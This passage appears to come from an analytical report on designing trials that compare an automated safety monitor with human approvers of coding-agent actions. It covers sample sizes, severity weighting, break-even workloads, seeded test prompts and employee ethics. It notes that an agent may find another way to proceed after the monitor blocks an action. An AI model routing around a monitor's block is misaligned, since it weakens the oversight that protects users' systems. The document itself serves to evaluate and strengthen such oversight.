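With 10 dangerous actions, the monitor might disagree with a typical approver on eight and be right each time (mid-p = 0.004). Ten actions would often be enough to show that the monitor is better than people like the August testers. Against the attentive approver, a more likely result is that the monitor is right in two disagreements and the approver in one (mid-p = 0.63), which is no evidence that either is better.

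The test results have to be independent, so the study needs many different commands, and the analysis should account for people who answer several tests each.

### How many dangerous actions the test needs

*Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, the plan for a dental trial, gives a standard formula for the sample size. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, the number of dangerous actions is

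$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_b+p_c} + 0.84\sqrt{p_b+p_c-(p_b-p_c)^2}\right)^2}{(p_b-p_c)^2}$$

Here *p<sub>b</sub>* is the expected share of dangerous actions that only the monitor stops, and *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share that only the approver stops. Suppose the monitor misses 11%, an attentive approver misses 20%, and their misses are independent. Then *p<sub>b</sub>* is 0.89 × 0.20 = 0.178, *p<sub>c</sub>* is 0.80 × 0.11 = 0.088, and *n* is 256. To test whether the monitor is worse by less than a margin, the formula adds the margin to *p<sub>b</sub>*.

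| What the study has to show | Assumption | Dangerous actions needed | Real actions that would supply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor beats typical approvers | Same results as in August | 8 | 8,000 |
| Monitor beats attentive approvers | Misses 11% and 20%, unrelated | 256 | 256,000 |
| Monitor beats attentive approvers | The same, but people also miss everything the monitor misses | 85 | 85,000 |
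| Monitor is less than 5 points worse than attentive approvers | Both miss 11%, unrelated | 770 | 770,000 |

The last column assumes that 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous. The 8 in the first row is a rough figure because the formula is an approximation for large samples. Eight commands are also too few to judge a monitor on.

The second and third rows differ threefold because they are based on different amounts of overlap between the monitor's misses and the human approvers' misses, and nobody knows the actual overlap in advance. In *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies*, McCray, Titman and colleagues (2017) describe planning a comparison of two ways to diagnose pancreatic cancer. Depending on the overlap, they needed between 186 and 598 patients to compare the catch rates. They recommend planning to estimate the overlap partway through and recalculate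 the sample size then. They expected 47% of patients to have cancer, and if they had expected only 1 in 1,000, the upper figure would have been about 281,000.

With one test seeded per 1,000 prompts, 200 typical approvers would produce 256 tests after 1,280 prompts each, or about 13 working days. The attentive group would need more time, because reading 256,000 prompts at 30 seconds each would take more than 2,100 hours.

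Raising the seeded rate to 1 in 50 would cut this to about 107 hours, but people catch a larger share of dangerous actions when those actions are more common. By the same logarithmic estimate, a catch rate of 80% at 1 in 50 would fall to about 65% at 1 in 1,000. That drop of about 15 points is larger than the difference the study is meant to detect, so the company would need at least a smaller attentive group working at the realistic rate.

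### Severity

A severity scale like the one Anthropic used for flagged sessions would keep many trivial catches from hiding a few disastrous misses.

Suppose 8 of the 10 dangerous actions would each take an hour to repair and the other 2 would take 100 hours each. An attentive approver who misses 20% of both kinds leaves about 42 hours of repairs on average. A monitor that misses 11% of both kinds leaves about 23 hours. But if all the monitor's misses are among the two serious actions, it leaves an average of 110 hours with the same overall miss rate of 11%.

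A study can detect this only if it includes enough serious actions, so the seeded tests should contain a larger share of them than real accidents do. Researchers can weight the results to match how often each kind occurs in practice. They should still publish the separate rates for each kind, because the weights depend on estimates of how common each accident is and how much harm it does.

### When more work cancels the advantage

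Total harm also depends on how many dangerous actions the agents propose. The typical approver's miss rate is about 7.8 times the monitor's (0.864 divided by 0.110). If switching to the monitor multiplied the number of dangerous proposals by 7.8, the company would have as many accidents as before. Given the uncertainty in the August counts, this break-even point is between 6.6 and 9.3, assuming the accidents are equally serious.

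The break-even point is much lower for a company with attentive approvers. At their assumed miss rate of 20%, it is 1.8, so the monitor would lose its advantage before the number of dangerous proposals doubled.

Anthropic's figure of nine times longer between interruptions measures how long the agent works before stopping for the user, which can change without any change in what the agent does. Suppose an agent used to stop every 10 minutes during a 90-minute job and now stops only at the end. It works nine times longer between interruptions but does the same job and proposes the same dangerous actions. So although the figure is higher than 7.8, it doesn't show that auto mode causes more accidents than it prevents.

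Fewer interruptions can also lead people to run agents for more hours, because they no longer have to sit with them. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Anthropic that he usually runs three or four sessions at once, and that one agent had worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Suppose someone who used to run one session for eight hours a day now runs four, plus a seven-hour session at night. That is 39 hours of agent work instead of 8, or 4.9 times as much. If dangerous proposals grew in proportion, the monitor would still let through fewer than a typical approver did at the original workload, but more than an attentive approver did.

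To calculate the multiplier it needs, a company should divide the number of dangerous proposals per employee per week with the monitor by the number without it. It should randomly assign employees to the two arrangements, since those who volunteer for auto mode may already be the heaviest users. It should also report how much useful work employees finish under each arrangement. Five times the work with two-thirds of the accidents may be a good result, but a company with one irreplaceable database will care more about total accidents than about accidents per task.

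### After a block

Testing a monitor on recorded actions shows whether it blocks them, but not what happens next. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent may find another way to proceed after a block. After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns the decisions to the user, or ends the run if the agent is unattended.

The table shows what would happen in the 10,000-action example if some of the blocked actions went back to people like the August testers, who approved 85% of the commands the monitor blocked.

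| Share of blocks that return to a typical approver | Dangerous actions that go ahead | Break-even increase in dangerous proposals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 7.8 times |
| 10% | 1.9 | 4.6 times |
| 50% | 4.9 | 1.8 times |
| All | 8.7 | None |

Real users might be more careful with an action they knew the monitor had blocked, but the people in Yan's experiment approved nearly half of the overreach that a monitor referred to them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* suggests referring only uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. A company could test that design as another arrangement in the same study.

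This part of the study has to compare whole work sessions, because the agent's second attempt depends on how the first one ended and researchers can't reconstruct it from a recording. Sessions under each arrangement should begin with the same kinds of task, and the researchers should measure the harm done, the work finished and the time people spent.

Counting accidents alone would take a long time. At 2.0 accidents per 10,000 actions with an attentive approver and 1.1 with the monitor, each group would need nearly 300,000 actions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The seeded tests are therefore needed to measure miss rates, while the work sessions show how often agents propose dangerous actions and what happens after a block.

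### How long a result lasts

A comparison applies only to the versions it tested. In its August announcement, Anthropic noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review a week earlier, which could change the results of one of Anthropic's comparisons. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks attach an expiry date to any claim that an agent is reliable, and that the claim can end earlier after events such as a model update or a new tool. The company could cheaply run a new monitor on its stored actions. It would have to recruit people again if the approval prompts changed, or if years of working with agents had changed how people read them.

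*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that such experiments need money and expertise that small businesses may lack. A checklist is cheaper, but it might confirm only that the approver is trained and has a stop button. The paper suggests using experiments where a checklist leaves the answer unclear. A small company could reuse the results for human approvers from a larger company with similar staff and prompts. It could then focus on testing the monitor against its own company rules.

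### Running seeded tests on people at work

Unlike the August experiment, seeded tests in live work involve people doing their jobs on real systems. Cowley and colleagues recommend ethical review for any study of human performance. Yan had no access to a review board, so the experiment went ahead without formal review, though participants gave informed consent and the simulation touched no real accounts. Outside review is more necessary when a company tests its own employees, because they may find it hard to refuse.

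The company can tell employees that tests will occur without telling them when. It should explain what it records and who will see the data, and let people opt out without a penalty. If many opt out, it should report the number, since the least attentive approvers may be the most likely to do so.

The software should also discard the approver's answer to each fake request and then show the real request. The August experiment changed only the text of a real prompt. In live work, someone who approved the fake text would also be authorizing the real action without having seen it. The software must also keep refusals of fake requests from reaching the agent, which would otherwise change its plans because of something it never proposed.

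The study also needs a rule for real dangerous actions. If the silent monitor flags an action that a person has just approved, the software should save the person's answer and hold the action for a second check, because researchers can't let an action delete a database just to record the result. The study can still count the approval as a miss, but these delays may make people more cautious or lead them to rely on the second check.

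Seeded tests could also make people less careful. An employee who knows that the software blocks every fake request may assume a shocking one is a test and approve it. Others might report a fake as a real incident and set off an investigation, so the security team needs to know about the tests. Employees should learn at the end of a session or of the trial which requests were fake, or they may blame the agent for things it never tried to do. Telling them immediately would train them during the study.

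Managers should see only group results, because individual scores are far too noisy to show whether one employee is careless and shouldn't be used for discipline. With five tests each, someone who normally catches 80% of dangerous actions would miss two or more about 26% of the time by chance. Pooled across a few hundred people, the scores are good enough to compare arrangements. Withholding individual scores would also give people less reason to refuse everything during the trial.
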